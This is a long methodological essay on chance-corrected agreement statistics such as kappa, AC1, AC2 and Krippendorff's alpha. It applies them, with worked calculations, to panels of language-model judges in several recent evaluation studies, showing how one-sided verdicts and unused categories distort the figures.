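The chance-agreement term in Gwet's AC1 reaches its maximum, 1/q, when the verdicts are spread evenly across the q categories. Zec and colleagues note that it can't exceed 0.5 even if some raters classify entirely at random.

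For the panel of three with ten lone dissents, Fleiss' kappa is −0.03 but AC1 is 0.93. Observed agreement (Po) is 0.933, and because 290 of the 300 verdicts are passes, AC1's chance agreement (Pe) is 0.064. Gwet's own motivating example has a similar gap. Two raters both classified 118 of 125 people as positive and disagreed on the other seven, which gives a Scott's pi of −0.03 and an AC1 of 0.94.

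### Agreement on each verdict separately

Specific agreement measures agreement on one category at a time. Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting two such figures in 1990 as a way out of the kappa paradoxes. If a is the share of items on which both judges choose A, d the share on which both choose B, and b and c the two kinds of split, then

agreement on A = 2a/(2a + b + c) and agreement on B = 2d/(2d + b + c).

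For the one-sided pair, these are 190/194, or 0.98, for A and 2/6, or 0.33, for B. Each figure is the chance that, when one judge picked at random has preferred that answer on a prompt, the other judge did too.

Po is the average of these two figures, weighted by how often the judges gave each verdict: 0.97 × 0.979 + 0.03 × 0.333 = 0.96. If agreement on B fell to zero, Po would drop by only one percentage point. Scott's pi is the sum of the two figures minus 1, or 0.979 + 0.333 − 1 = 0.31. Cohen's kappa has the same value here because the two judges chose A equally often. The prevalence paradox arises largely because Po weights each verdict by its frequency, while pi weights both equally.

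Annotators are also unlikely to reach high agreement on the rare category by chance. Artstein describes a text of over 19,000 words and symbols in which only about 200 belong to passages that rename a gene. Two annotators who marked 200 each, with no overlap, would still agree on 98 per cent of the text. At 19,000 items their AC1 would be 0.98 and their PABAK 0.96, but their agreement on gene renaming would be zero.

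Specific agreement has no correction for chance, so readers need the verdict rates to interpret it. Judges who each chose B at random 3 per cent of the time would have a specific agreement on B of 0.03, which makes 0.33 look better. But like kappa, the 0.33 depends on the one prompt where both judges preferred B, and it would be zero if both had preferred A there.

### Bangdiwala's B and phi

Bangdiwala's B comes from a chart with one rectangle for each category, as wide as one judge's total for that category and as high as the other's. Inside each rectangle is a dark square whose side is the number of items both judges put in that category. B is the total dark area divided by the total area of the rectangles. For the one-sided pair it is (95² + 1²)/(97² + 3²), or 0.96. Squaring makes the large category even more dominant than it is in Po, since the single joint verdict for answer B contributes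 1 of the 9,026 units of dark area.

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* recommends B, a statistic its second author devised, over kappa. B changes less than kappa across the paper's 14 sample tables. But two judges whose verdicts divide evenly over all four cells, as they would if both tossed coins, get a B of 0.25. B is zero only when the judges never agree, so readers can't interpret it the way they interpret kappa.

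The phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no verdicts, is 0.31 here. It equals kappa because the two judges give each verdict at the same rate.

### Two judges who ignore the items

If two judges each chose "A" at random 95 per cent of the time, independently and without reading the answers, they would both choose A on 90.25 per cent of prompts and both choose B on 0.25 per cent, so their observed agreement (Po) would be 0.905. Artstein and Poesio use the same percentages to show that an observed agreement of 90 per cent can be slightly worse than chance.

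Observed agreement and chance agreement under Cohen's definition are both 0.905, so kappa is 0. PABAK is 2 × 0.905 − 1, or 0.81. AC1 has a chance term of 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.095, and comes to 0.81/0.905, or 0.90. Agreement on A is 0.95 and agreement on B is 0.05, the same as the rates at which the judges gave those verdicts.

| How often each judge says A | Observed agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
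|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.905 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The three coefficients define chance behavior the same way only for a judge who picks each verdict half the time. In kappa, a judge acting by chance keeps its usual verdict rates but ignores the items. In PABAK and AC1, such a judge is equally likely to give either verdict, so agreement that comes from a strong habit of choosing A counts as agreement beyond chance.

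AC1 could still be right here. A might really be better on every prompt, with two attentive judges who recognise this 90 per cent of the time and toss a coin otherwise. Each would then choose A 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes would be independent. On average they would produce the same table as the two judges who read nothing. Gwet's true reliability for the attentive pair is 0.895, which is also their AC1. The kappa of 0 fits the judges who read nothing and the AC1 of 0.90 fits the attentive pair, but a researcher can't tell from the verdicts alone which pair produced them. That requires outside evidence, such as prompts on which B is known to be better.

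The premise that judges guess only on some items can also lead to different coefficients. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* also covers a coefficient that Aickin proposed in 1990, which uses a similar premise but a different statistical model. For two categories it is Po × [1 − √(bc/ad)]. The one-sided pair scores 0.76 on it, and the judges who ignore the items score 0. But it can't be calculated if the judges never both give the rare verdict on the same item, which is when researchers most want an alternative to kappa.

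One remedy is to compare PABAK or AC1 with the value it would have for judges who ignored the items but had the same verdict rates. For the one-sided pair, this baseline is 0.88 for PABAK and 0.94 for AC1. The actual values, 0.92 and 0.958, are each 31 per cent of the way from their baseline to 1, and this proportion equals kappa. PABAK and AC1 can therefore be much higher than kappa on one-sided verdicts without providing any more evidence that the judges told the items apart.

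When positive verdicts are rare, raters can get a high AC1 by chance. In *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, Campagna, Lauri and colleagues (2024) had three readers examine 59 scans for infected hip and knee implants. In the first round the readers called five, four and four scans positive, and their AC1 was 0.90. Campagna and colleagues described any kappa or AC1 of 0.80 or more as excellent, but three readers who picked the same numbers of scans at random would have had an AC1 of about 0.84.

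The published figures, including an AC1 of 0.90, also imply that the readers disagreed on eight scans, so all three can have agreed on at most one positive scan. When one reader called a scan positive, another did so 38 per cent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.34. The readers agreed more often than chance would predict, but "excellent" describes only their agreement on negative scans. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) call it inappropriate to apply the Landis–Koch labels to AC1 because its values aren't comparable with those of kappa.

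### Categories that nobody uses

S and AC1 both depend on how many categories the judges could have chosen, including categories they never chose. Scott objected in 1955 that a researcher could raise S just by adding spurious options, and Artstein and Poesio repeat the objection. This is a practical problem for LLM judges because many pairwise prompts offer a tie.

The balanced pair of judges agree on 80 of 100 prompts and use A and B equally often, so their kappa, PABAK and AC1 are all 0.60. If they had also been allowed to declare a tie but never did, their verdicts would be identical, and kappa, pi and alpha would not change. But S would rise to 0.70 because its chance agreement would fall to one third. AC1 would rise to 0.73 because Gwet's formula would divide the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ), still 0.50, by 2 instead of 1. With five options, three of them unused, S would be 0.75 and AC1 0.77.

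An unused tie option raises both coefficients even for two judges who choose between A and B at random, giving them an S of 0.25 and an AC1 of 0.33. The effect is much smaller for the one-sided pair, where a third option raises S from 0.92 to 0.94 and AC1 by about 0.001, because both coefficients are already close to their maximum of 1. A researcher who reports either coefficient should say how many categories the formula used.

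### AC2 and partial credit

On an ordered scale, a 3 and a 4 are closer to agreement than a 1 and a 4. AC2 is AC1 with partial credit for near misses. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, sets out the formulas. Each pair of categories gets a weight between 0 and 1, with 1 for an exact match. Observed agreement is then the average weight over all pairs of verdicts. If T is the sum of all the weights in the q-by-q table, then

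Pe = T/[q(q − 1)] × Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ).

When only exact matches get credit, T equals q and the formula becomes the one for AC1. Weighted versions of the Brennan–Prediger coefficient instead use T/q² for chance agreement.

On a four-point scale, linear weights give credit of 0.67, 0.33 and 0 for verdicts one, two and three points apart. Quadratic weights give 0.89, 0.56 and 0. The choice of weights can change the result considerably. Suppose two judges both give a 4 to 90 answers, and on another ten one judge gives a 4 and the other a 3, with each judge giving the 3 five times. AC1 is 0.90, and AC2 is 0.96 with linear weights and 0.99 with quadratic weights. Kappa is −0.05 unweighted and with either set of weights.

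Quadratic weights leave kappa unchanged because the judges used only two neighbouring grades, so the weights cut observed disagreement and the disagreement kappa expects by chance to a ninth of their original sizes. AC2 calculates chance disagreement differently, and its value falls only from 0.97 to 0.91. Partial credit for near agreement therefore raises AC2 far more than weighted kappa or alpha when verdicts cluster at one end of a scale.

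Bernbeck, Ramalho and colleagues (2026), in *PrivDev*, used a language model to match 79 types of personal data in software with terms from a standard privacy vocabulary. Nine people then judged each match. Excluding the few "unclear" verdicts, 558 of 706 verdicts were "correct" and the rest were "too narrow", "too broad" or "wrong". On the same judgments, raw agreement was 0.72, alpha 0.25, AC1 0.68 and AC2 0.88. Much of this spread comes from the large share of "correct" verdicts.

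Bernbeck and colleagues scored the verdicts on a severity scale of 1 for correct, two thirds for too narrow, one half for too broad and 0 for wrong, and applied quadratic weights. If one annotator chose "correct" and another "too broad", that counted as three-quarters agreement. They had decided in advance that the matches would pass if raw agreement and AC2 both reached 0.70, and the matches passed. The annotators scored only slightly higher than they would have if they had ignored the matches and given verdicts at the same overall rates, which would have produced a raw agreement of 0.64 to 0.67 and an AC1 of roughly 0.59 to 0.63.

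Bernbeck and colleagues attribute the low alpha to the large share of "correct" verdicts. For ten matches that involve specially protected data, such as health records, alpha was only 0.06, while AC2 was again 0.88. They interpret this low alpha as real disagreement in a small, high-stakes sample and flag it for attention. That interpretation is sensible, but AC2 alone would have given them no reason to examine these matches more closely.

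### Choosing a judge at Bloomberg Law

In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) compared six language models as judges for Bloomberg Law, a legal research service. The judges rated the relevance of passages retrieved for 117 legal queries on a scale from 1 to 4. Pradhan and colleagues compared each judge's ratings with human ratings using seven statistics, including Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, which measure how similarly two raters order the items.

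| Judge | Alpha | AC2, linear | AC2, quadratic | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Mistral | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
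| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Pradhan and colleagues conclude that alpha can mislead when ratings are skewed and recommend AC2 and rank correlations for selecting a judge, but replacing alpha with AC2 would not have changed the selection in their data. GPT-4o comes first on all seven statistics, and Mistral comes second on alpha and on both versions of AC2. The linear version of AC2 keeps alpha's order except that it breaks a tie for third place. The quadratic version ranks Llama 2 above the larger Prometheus model by 0.01.

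The rank correlations change the order of the judges much more. Llama 2 has the lowest exact agreement and the lowest kappa of the six but the second-highest Spearman correlation. It apparently ranked passages roughly as the human raters did but used the scale differently. Which measure matters more depends on what a researcher wants from a judge, and a better correction for chance wouldn't settle that.

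The comparison isn't a good test of the prevalence paradox, which requires high exact agreement, because even the best judge matched the human ratings exactly only 56 per cent of the time. Alpha is also higher than linear AC2 for five of the six judges. Pradhan and colleagues publish skewness figures, which reach 5.13 for one kind of factual error, but only for the ratings they used to compare two search systems. How one-sided the ratings in this table were is unknown.

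The paper's appendix also wrongly attributes AC2's stability to a denominator proportional to 1 − Σpₖ². That quantity is the expected disagreement in pi and, apart from a small-sample correction, in alpha, and it shrinks to zero as one category takes over. In Gwet's formula for AC2, it appears in the chance term, so the denominator grows towards 1.

All six judges date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations behind current models, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would match human raters on this task. The comparison between coefficients, however, doesn't depend on how good the judges are.

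### The coefficients side by side

The table below gives each coefficient for the one-sided pair and for the two judges that pick A 95 per cent of the time without reading anything. With two categories and credit only for exact matches, AC2 equals AC1.

| Coefficient | Chance term | One-sided pair | Judges who ignore the items | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | None | 0.96 | 0.905 | High whenever one verdict dominates |
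| Cohen's kappa | Each judge's own verdict rates | 0.31 | 0 | Unstable when the rare verdict has few cases |
| Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa | Pooled rates, p² + (1 − p)² | 0.31 | 0 | Same as Cohen's kappa |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled rates, drawn without replacement | 0.32 | About 0 | Same as Cohen's kappa |
| PABAK, S and Brennan–Prediger | 1/q, or one half for two categories | 0.92 | 0.81 | Rewards a shared habit; rises with unused categories |
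| AC1 | 2p(1 − p) for two categories | 0.96 | 0.90 | Rewards a shared habit even more; rises with unused categories |
| Agreement on A | None | 0.98 | 0.95 | High whenever A dominates |
| Agreement on B | None | 0.33 | 0.05 | Rests on very few items |
| Bangdiwala's B | Areas set by the judges' totals | 0.96 | 0.90 | The common verdict dominates; zero doesn't mean chance |
| Phi | Each judge's own verdict rates | 0.31 | 0 | Same paradox as kappa |
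| Aickin's coefficient | Estimated from a model of guessing | 0.76 | 0 | Can't be calculated if the judges never agree on B |

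## Judge panels that mark answers pass or fail

Studies of LLM judges rarely publish every vote, but readers can often reconstruct the coefficients from the unanimity rate and the verdict rates. This is possible for the panel used by Peters and colleagues, which had a kappa of 0.29 at 93 per cent unanimity on one of three sets of questions. They gave three chatbots a short passage about a party's position before the 2025 German or Dutch election and asked them to explain that position. In some conditions the passage was missing, vague or contradictory. Three smaller models from other companies (Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5) then answered yes-or-no questions about each explanation. The Faithfulness questions cover whether the explanation matches the passage, the Impartiality questions cover whether it praises, criticises or softens the party's view, and the Epistemic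 Calibration questions cover whether it sounds as certain as the evidence allows.

| Questions | Prevalence | Unanimity rate | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.953 | 0.934 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Faithfulness | 0.449 | 0.819 | 0.879 | 0.505 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Epistemic Calibration | 0.359 | 0.925 | 0.950 | 0.540 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

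Each kappa can be calculated from the prevalence and the unanimity rate. For Impartiality, observed agreement (Po) is 0.930 + 0.070/3, or 0.953, and chance agreement (Pe) is 0.966² + 0.034², or 0.934. Kappa is therefore (0.953 − 0.934)/(1 − 0.934), or 0.29. The same calculation reproduces the other two kappas to within rounding.

The judges disagreed about equally often on Impartiality (4.7 per cent of pairs) and Epistemic Calibration (5.0 per cent). They would be expected to disagree by chance in 6.6 per cent of pairs on Impartiality but 46 per cent on Epistemic Calibration, and that difference accounts for almost all of the gap between their agreement scores of 0.29 and 0.89, respectively. Under AC1, Impartiality scores higher than Epistemic Calibration.

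Peters and colleagues report both coefficients and say that high pass rates make kappa underestimate agreement. But the Impartiality kappa does reflect real disagreement about which explanations to fail. When one judge failed an explanation on an Impartiality question, a second judge also failed it only 31 per cent of the time. That is well above the 3.4 per cent expected from judges who ignored the explanations, but it leaves much doubt about which explanations were biased. AC1 is hardly affected by this disagreement, since judges who ignored the explanations and kept the same pass rate would have scored 0.93.

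Most of the disagreement comes from one question, whether the explanation softens the party's rhetoric. This question accounts for a fifth of the Impartiality verdicts but about two thirds of the splits. The judges were unanimous on it for 76 per cent of explanations, and their pass rates ranged from 83 to 91 per cent. Its AC1 was 0.79, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for the other four Impartiality questions.

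Some of this disagreement arises because a judge can give different verdicts when asked the same question again, which limits how consistently it can agree with another judge. Peters and colleagues asked each judge the Impartiality questions three times and kept its most frequent answer. The three answers differed for 1.3 per cent of Gemini's verdicts, 6.3 per cent of DeepSeek's and 9.2 per cent of MiMo's. On the question about softened rhetoric, they differed for 18.2 per cent of verdicts.

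### Questions where "yes" can be good or bad

The two higher kappas are harder to interpret than they look, because the prevalence figures behind them don't seem to be pass rates. Peters and colleagues describe prevalence as the share of passing verdicts, which is 36 per cent for Epistemic Calibration. Yet the chatbots' average score on that rubric was 85 per cent in the German data and higher in the Dutch data. With 92.5 per cent unanimity, majority voting can shift the pass rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, so 36 and 85 per cent can't both be pass rates.

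The share of "yes" answers fits the figure in the table much better. For a faithful explanation, the judge should answer "yes" when asked whether it captures the party's stance and "no" when asked whether it adds new claims. A perfect set of explanations would therefore receive 50 per cent yeses, close to the 45 per cent in the table. On Impartiality, "no" is the passing answer to every question, so counting "no" answers gives the same result as counting passes.

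Recording answers as pass or fail instead of yes or no changes kappa but not observed agreement if it switches the labels on only some of the questions. Suppose three judges never read the explanations and always answer "yes" to the question about stance and "no" to the question about new claims. They would always agree, and half their answers would be "yes", so their kappa would be 1. If the researcher recorded the same answers as passes and fails, every verdict would be a pass and kappa would be undefined.

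If the published figures are based on yes-or-no answers, coding those answers as pass or fail would lower the figures. The Epistemic Calibration kappa would be about 0.80 at a pass rate of 85 per cent. The Faithfulness kappa would fall further, to 0.53 at a pass rate of 85 per cent and 0.33 at 90 per cent, because the judges disagreed more often. The paper's average Faithfulness score is between 85 and 98 per cent. The difference between 0.29 and 0.76 may therefore come more from the wording of the questions than from how well the judges recognise each kind of fault.

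### When dissenters are always alone

In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five models from five companies sort 6,675 requests from eight existing collections by whether they asked for code or knowledge. One judge's provider blocked 123 requests, so the agreement figures cover the 6,552 that all five judges labelled. Po was 0.904 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.77. Agreement differed greatly among the seven collections with enough items for an interval.

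| Items with five verdicts | Majority label is "code" | Observed agreement | Fleiss' kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,995 | 99.9% | 0.925 | −0.020 | −0.035 to 0.001 |
| 472 | 100% | 0.975 | −0.012 | −0.017 to −0.008 |
| 320 | 100% | 0.989 | −0.006 | −0.009 to −0.003 |
| 160 | 100% | 0.850 | −0.081 | −0.099 to −0.064 |
| 1,377 | 71% | 0.901 | 0.768 | 0.743 to 0.791 |
| 1,814 | 39% | 0.839 | 0.664 | 0.642 to 0.686 |
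| 405 | 24% | 0.963 | 0.910 | 0.878 to 0.939 |

The four collections with negative kappas supply 45 per cent of the items used to calculate the overall figure of 0.77. Young and Moody call kappa uninformative on these four and recommend summarising them with observed agreement instead.

The 160-item collection is the best test of that advice because its votes are known. All five judges chose "code" for 100 requests, and on the other 60 one judge chose "knowledge" while the other four chose "code". A four-to-one split leaves six of the ten pairs of judges in agreement, so

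Po = (100 + 60 × 0.6)/160 = 0.85.

Of the 800 verdicts, 60 (7.5 per cent) were "knowledge", so chance agreement is 0.925² + 0.075² = 0.861. Observed agreement is 0.85, which gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.861)/(1 − 0.861) = −0.08. PABAK is 0.70 and AC1 is 0.83.

Kappa here equals −q/(1 − q), the value for panels in which dissenters are always alone, so no two judges ever chose "knowledge" for the same request. If the 60 dissents had been split equally among the five judges and had fallen on requests at random, about nine pairs of dissents would have coincided, but none did. The most likely explanation is that one judge supplied most or all of the dissents, unless the judges somehow avoided each other's.

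The dissenter is plausibly Nvidia's Nemotron model, which chose "code" for 61 per cent of all 6,675 requests, while the other judges chose it for 69 to 74 per cent. Nemotron's kappa with each of the other judges was between 0.63 and 0.73, compared with 0.80 to 0.87 among the others. Removing it raised the panel's kappa from 0.77 to 0.83. If Nemotron was the dissenter on all 60 requests, it disagreed with the rest of the panel on more than a third of this collection. That would suggest it interprets the two categories differently, which matters even though the majority label was the same every time. Each judge's verdict rate on the collection would identify the dissenter, which neither kappa nor Po can do.

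Observed agreement (Po) is almost the same in the 160-item collection (0.850) and the 1,814-item collection (0.839), but Po alone would hide how much the two differ. In the larger collection, judges usually agreed on which requests belonged to each type, and kappa is 0.66. The smaller collection doesn't show whether judges could do this, because the panel as a whole never put a request in the "knowledge" category.

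The published figures for the 320-item and 472-item collections fit the same pattern, with nine and 29 lone dissents respectively. These low counts are little cause for concern. The 160-item collection has 60 lone dissents, yet the three kappas are similar, all slightly below zero.

The narrow intervals around these kappas can give a false sense of certainty. Young and Moody calculated them with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a sample of the same size from the original items, allowing repeats. No resample of the 160 requests can include a request with two "knowledge" verdicts, because the original sample has none. Kappa is therefore −q/(1 − q) in every resample, and only the number of lone dissents varies. If that number ranges from 48 to 72, kappa ranges from −0.064 to −0.099, which matches the published interval.

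The interval leaves out the most important uncertainty, which is that the sample may have missed rare requests for which all five judges would choose "knowledge". If just one of the 100 unanimous requests had been of this kind, kappa would have been −0.005, and with three it would have been 0.12. Both values are far outside the interval. If one request in 160 were of this kind in the wider population, a sample of 160 would still contain none 37 per cent of the time.

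### A single answer can decide alpha

An even smaller change can move alpha from zero to a value that researchers would normally call good. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge chatbot answers on six yes-or-no criteria, including whether the chatbot refused, whether its answer was safe and whether it gave warnings. One set had 300 answers to requests for advice in regulated fields, such as finance, or for decisions about people. Another had 56 answers to requests about violence, crime and other overt harms. The researchers machine-translated each English request and answer into five other languages, so they could also measure how often a judge agreed with itself across the six versions.

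On refusal in the advice set, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with itself in 99.88 per cent of comparisons between versions and had an alpha of 0.86. Cohere's Command-A and Google's Gemma 3 both had self-agreement of 99.89 per cent and an alpha of 0.00.

These figures would result if Command-A had called just one version of one answer a refusal. A single dissent always gives an alpha of exactly zero. Gemini's alpha would fit seven refusal verdicts, six for all the versions of one answer and one for a single version of another. If so, each judge was inconsistent once in roughly 1,700 or 1,800 verdicts, and the gap between their alphas of 0.86 and 0.00 comes from one answer that Gemini recognised as a refusal in every language. GPT-4o mini never called anything in this set a refusal, so its agreement was 100 per cent and its alpha was undefined.

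When Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested the judges on ten rewordings of each English answer in the advice set, the alphas for refusal rose to 0.66 for Command-A and 0.82 for Gemma, although their agreement fell slightly, to 99.47 and 99.68 per cent. Alpha rose because the rewordings produced more varied verdicts, which increased the disagreement expected by chance.

Agreement between different judges shows the same sensitivity. These are the figures for the English answers:

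| Criterion | Advice: agreement | Advice: alpha | Overt harms: agreement | Overt harms: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Helpfulness | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |
| Warnings | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Safety | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |

In the advice set, alpha is higher for explanation than for refusal, although the judges disagreed about explanations roughly 100 times as often. A single answer on which the six judges split three to three would be enough to produce the 0.40 for refusal. In the other languages, agreement on refusal was always above 99 per cent while alpha ranged from 0.05 in Telugu to 0.60 in Arabic and Hindi. (The published French and Farsi results for this set are identical on all six criteria, possibly because of a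 copying error.)

Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that one-sided verdicts can lower alpha even when judges often agree. When they interpret their results, however, they focus on the limits of raw agreement, saying that high raw agreement reflects "label prevalence rather than genuine evaluation reliability". They treat a judge as reliable only where both agreement and alpha are high.

For refusal in the advice set, there is no good evidence that the judges are reliable. That doesn't mean they can't recognise refusals, since the same six models had an alpha of 0.90 on the answers about overt harms, where refusals were common. But that result doesn't fully settle whether they can recognise refusals in the advice set. The refusals in the overt-harms set were mostly standard phrases, and a chatbot that partly declines to give financial advice may be harder to classify.

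The prevalence paradox doesn't explain the low alpha for safety. In the advice set, alpha was −0.04, and the judges agreed on only 74 per cent of comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges mostly called them safe. GPT-4o mini gave the same safety verdict to every answer in every language. Individual judges can therefore be consistent while applying different definitions of safety, and a low alpha accurately reflects their disagreement.

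The six models are now at least a generation behind current ones, so their scores say little about how today's judges would do.

### Judges with different thresholds

A low kappa can result from one-sided verdicts and a real difference in strictness between judges at the same time. Brackin (2026), in *Privacy Washing*, looked for company privacy policies that contradict themselves, for example by promising not to share data and later describing how the company shares it with advertisers. An automated filter selected 293 pairs of statements from the policies of 123 companies. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then judged whether each pair was a contradiction. All three agreed on 83.6 per cent of pairs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48 and a PABAK of 0.78.

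Brackin attributes the low kappa to the rarity of contradictions, which made up about 12 per cent of verdicts. But the judges also found contradictions at very different rates. The Google model found them in 6.5 per cent of pairs, the Anthropic model in 13.0 per cent and the OpenAI model in 16.4 per cent. The published counts imply that all three judges found a contradiction in 12 pairs, exactly two did in 21 pairs and only one did in 27 pairs. When one judge found a contradiction, each of the other two agreed 54 per cent of the time on average.

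Some disagreement was unavoidable because the judges found contradictions at different rates. Of the 293 pairs, the Google model marked 19 as contradictions, the Anthropic model 38 and the OpenAI model 48. If all three had ranked the pairs in the same order, from the clearest contradiction to the least clear, and differed only in how clear a contradiction had to be to count, the Google and Anthropic models would have disagreed on 19 pairs, the Anthropic and OpenAI models on ten, and the Google and OpenAI models on 29. That makes 58 disagreements. The judges actually had 96, so at least 60 per cent of their disagreement follows from the difference in rates. Even with perfect agreement on the ranking, kappa could not have exceeded 0.69.

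The difference in thresholds affects the study's main result. A majority vote found 33 contradictions, one of which Brackin removed after an audit. The Google model voted against calling 16 of the 33 contradictions. A unanimous rule would have found 12, and counting any single vote would have found 60. Brackin notes that the choice between a majority and a unanimous rule creates more uncertainty than the statistical intervals show. The PABAK of 0.78 doesn't reflect this, because most of the agreement it measures is on the 233 pairs in which no judge saw a contradiction.

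The panel also judged 663 pairs from 115 policies collected in 2015. Unanimity was slightly lower there, at 81.4 per cent, and PABAK fell to 0.75, but kappa rose to 0.57. Contradictions made up about 17 per cent of the verdicts, so more disagreement was expected by chance. The Google model was again the strictest, marking 11.6 per cent of pairs as contradictions against roughly 20 per cent for each of the others, but its kappa with both was 0.58, slightly above the 0.55 between the Anthropic and OpenAI models. A stricter judge does not necessarily have a lower pairwise kappa, so it helps to check the verdict rates as well.

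### What agreement cannot show without known answers

None of these four studies compared the judges' verdicts with independent correct verdicts. The political-information study had no human validation, the study of safety criteria had no reference labels, and human checks are planned for the other two. Their coefficients therefore can't reveal mistakes the judges share, like those of Kohli's nine judges.

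Labelling the same requests with different judges partly tests whether the labels depend on the choice of judges. Of the requests that Young and Moody used, 3,133 already had labels from an earlier panel of five commercial models, none of which was in the new panel. The two panels' majority labels matched on 94 per cent of these requests, and Cohen's kappa was 0.95 where both panels had reached a clear majority. Young and Moody take this as evidence that the distinction between the two types is real and not an artefact of particular judges. The agreement does make it unlikely that the labels depend on one model's quirks. But the two panels could still share errors, because both received the same instructions with the same eight worked examples, and models from different companies are trained on much of the same text.

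An early test by Brackin suggests that such errors may be common. A human reviewer examined 71 pairs of passages that the automated filter had flagged and considered 45 of them genuine contradictions. The panel, made up of the same three models, rejected 57 of the 71, so it must have rejected at least 31 of the pairs the reviewer accepted. Only one person reviewed the pairs and may have misjudged some, and the test used an earlier version of the system. Still, it shows why many unanimous "no contradiction" verdicts can't establish that the policies are consistent.

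Literature screening offers a better test because the correct labels are available. Researchers writing a systematic review first sort thousands of papers by title and abstract into those worth reading and those to exclude. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) tested nine language models on 34,528 papers from 24 published reviews. The original reviewers had included 12 per cent of these papers.

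Huotala and colleagues measured agreement between the models with AC1 instead of Cohen's kappa, because kappa could fall close to zero in reviews that include or exclude nearly everything. The mean AC1 was 0.83, yet the models missed about half the relevant papers on average. The share missed ranged from 34 per cent for GPT-4o to 58 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and, across reviews, from 18 to 85 per cent.

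Missing a relevant paper is a worse mistake in this task than including an irrelevant one, since someone will usually catch the irrelevant paper when reading the full text. But AC1 gives little weight to agreement on inclusion when most papers are excluded. Judging by their precision and recall, the models included about 14 per cent of papers on average. Screeners who included 14 per cent at random would have an AC1 of about 0.69 on the whole set.

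To measure accuracy, Huotala and colleagues chose the Matthews correlation coefficient, which they say handles uneven categories well. For two categories this is the phi coefficient, which behaves much like kappa when most items fall in one category. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the reviews' decisions on 86 per cent of papers but had a Matthews coefficient of only 0.39. Its Cohen's kappa with those decisions, calculated from its precision and recall, is also about 0.39. Huotala and colleagues therefore accept a low Matthews coefficient as a fair measure of accuracy but avoid kappa, a very similar statistic, when measuring agreement. That is defensible if the aim is only to describe how often the models agree, but if it is to find out whether they can pick out the relevant papers, kappa would be useful for the same reason as the Matthews coefficient.

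The problem persisted with newer models. Eight of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, raised the average Matthews coefficient across reviews only from 0.347 to 0.365 on a smaller sample of 1,726 papers.

Huotala and colleagues call high agreement between models ambiguous, and one of their reviews shows that models can agree and still be wrong. The models excluded an average of 74 per cent of its 104 candidate papers. All 104 were relevant, so whenever two models agreed to exclude a paper, both were wrong.

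Higher agreement can make a panel less useful. Suppose two models screen 1,000 papers, of which 120 are relevant. Each includes 125 papers, 60 of them relevant, which is roughly how the models in the study performed. If they make their mistakes independently, their AC1 is 0.77, their kappa is 0.18, and together they find about 90 of the relevant papers. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both coefficients rise to 1, but they find only 60.

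## Judge panels that choose between two answers

When one model wins most head-to-head comparisons, a panel's verdicts are as one-sided as those of a panel that passes nearly everything. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports judge agreement for both lopsided and close match-ups. They studied "vibe-testing", which means informally trying out models on one's own tasks, and automated it. LLM judges compared two models' solutions to short programming problems from the viewpoint of an imagined user, such as a beginner or an advanced developer. The two models received each problem in its original form, in a version rewritten to suit that user, and in a neutral paraphrase.

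The judges were GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B, but GPT-5.1 didn't judge the Gemini or Qwen match-ups because of the cost. The last column below is the disagreement expected by chance, calculated from the other two as (1 − Po)/(1 − kappa).

| Match-up | Observed agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Implied chance disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 v GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.1 v GPT-OSS-20B | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
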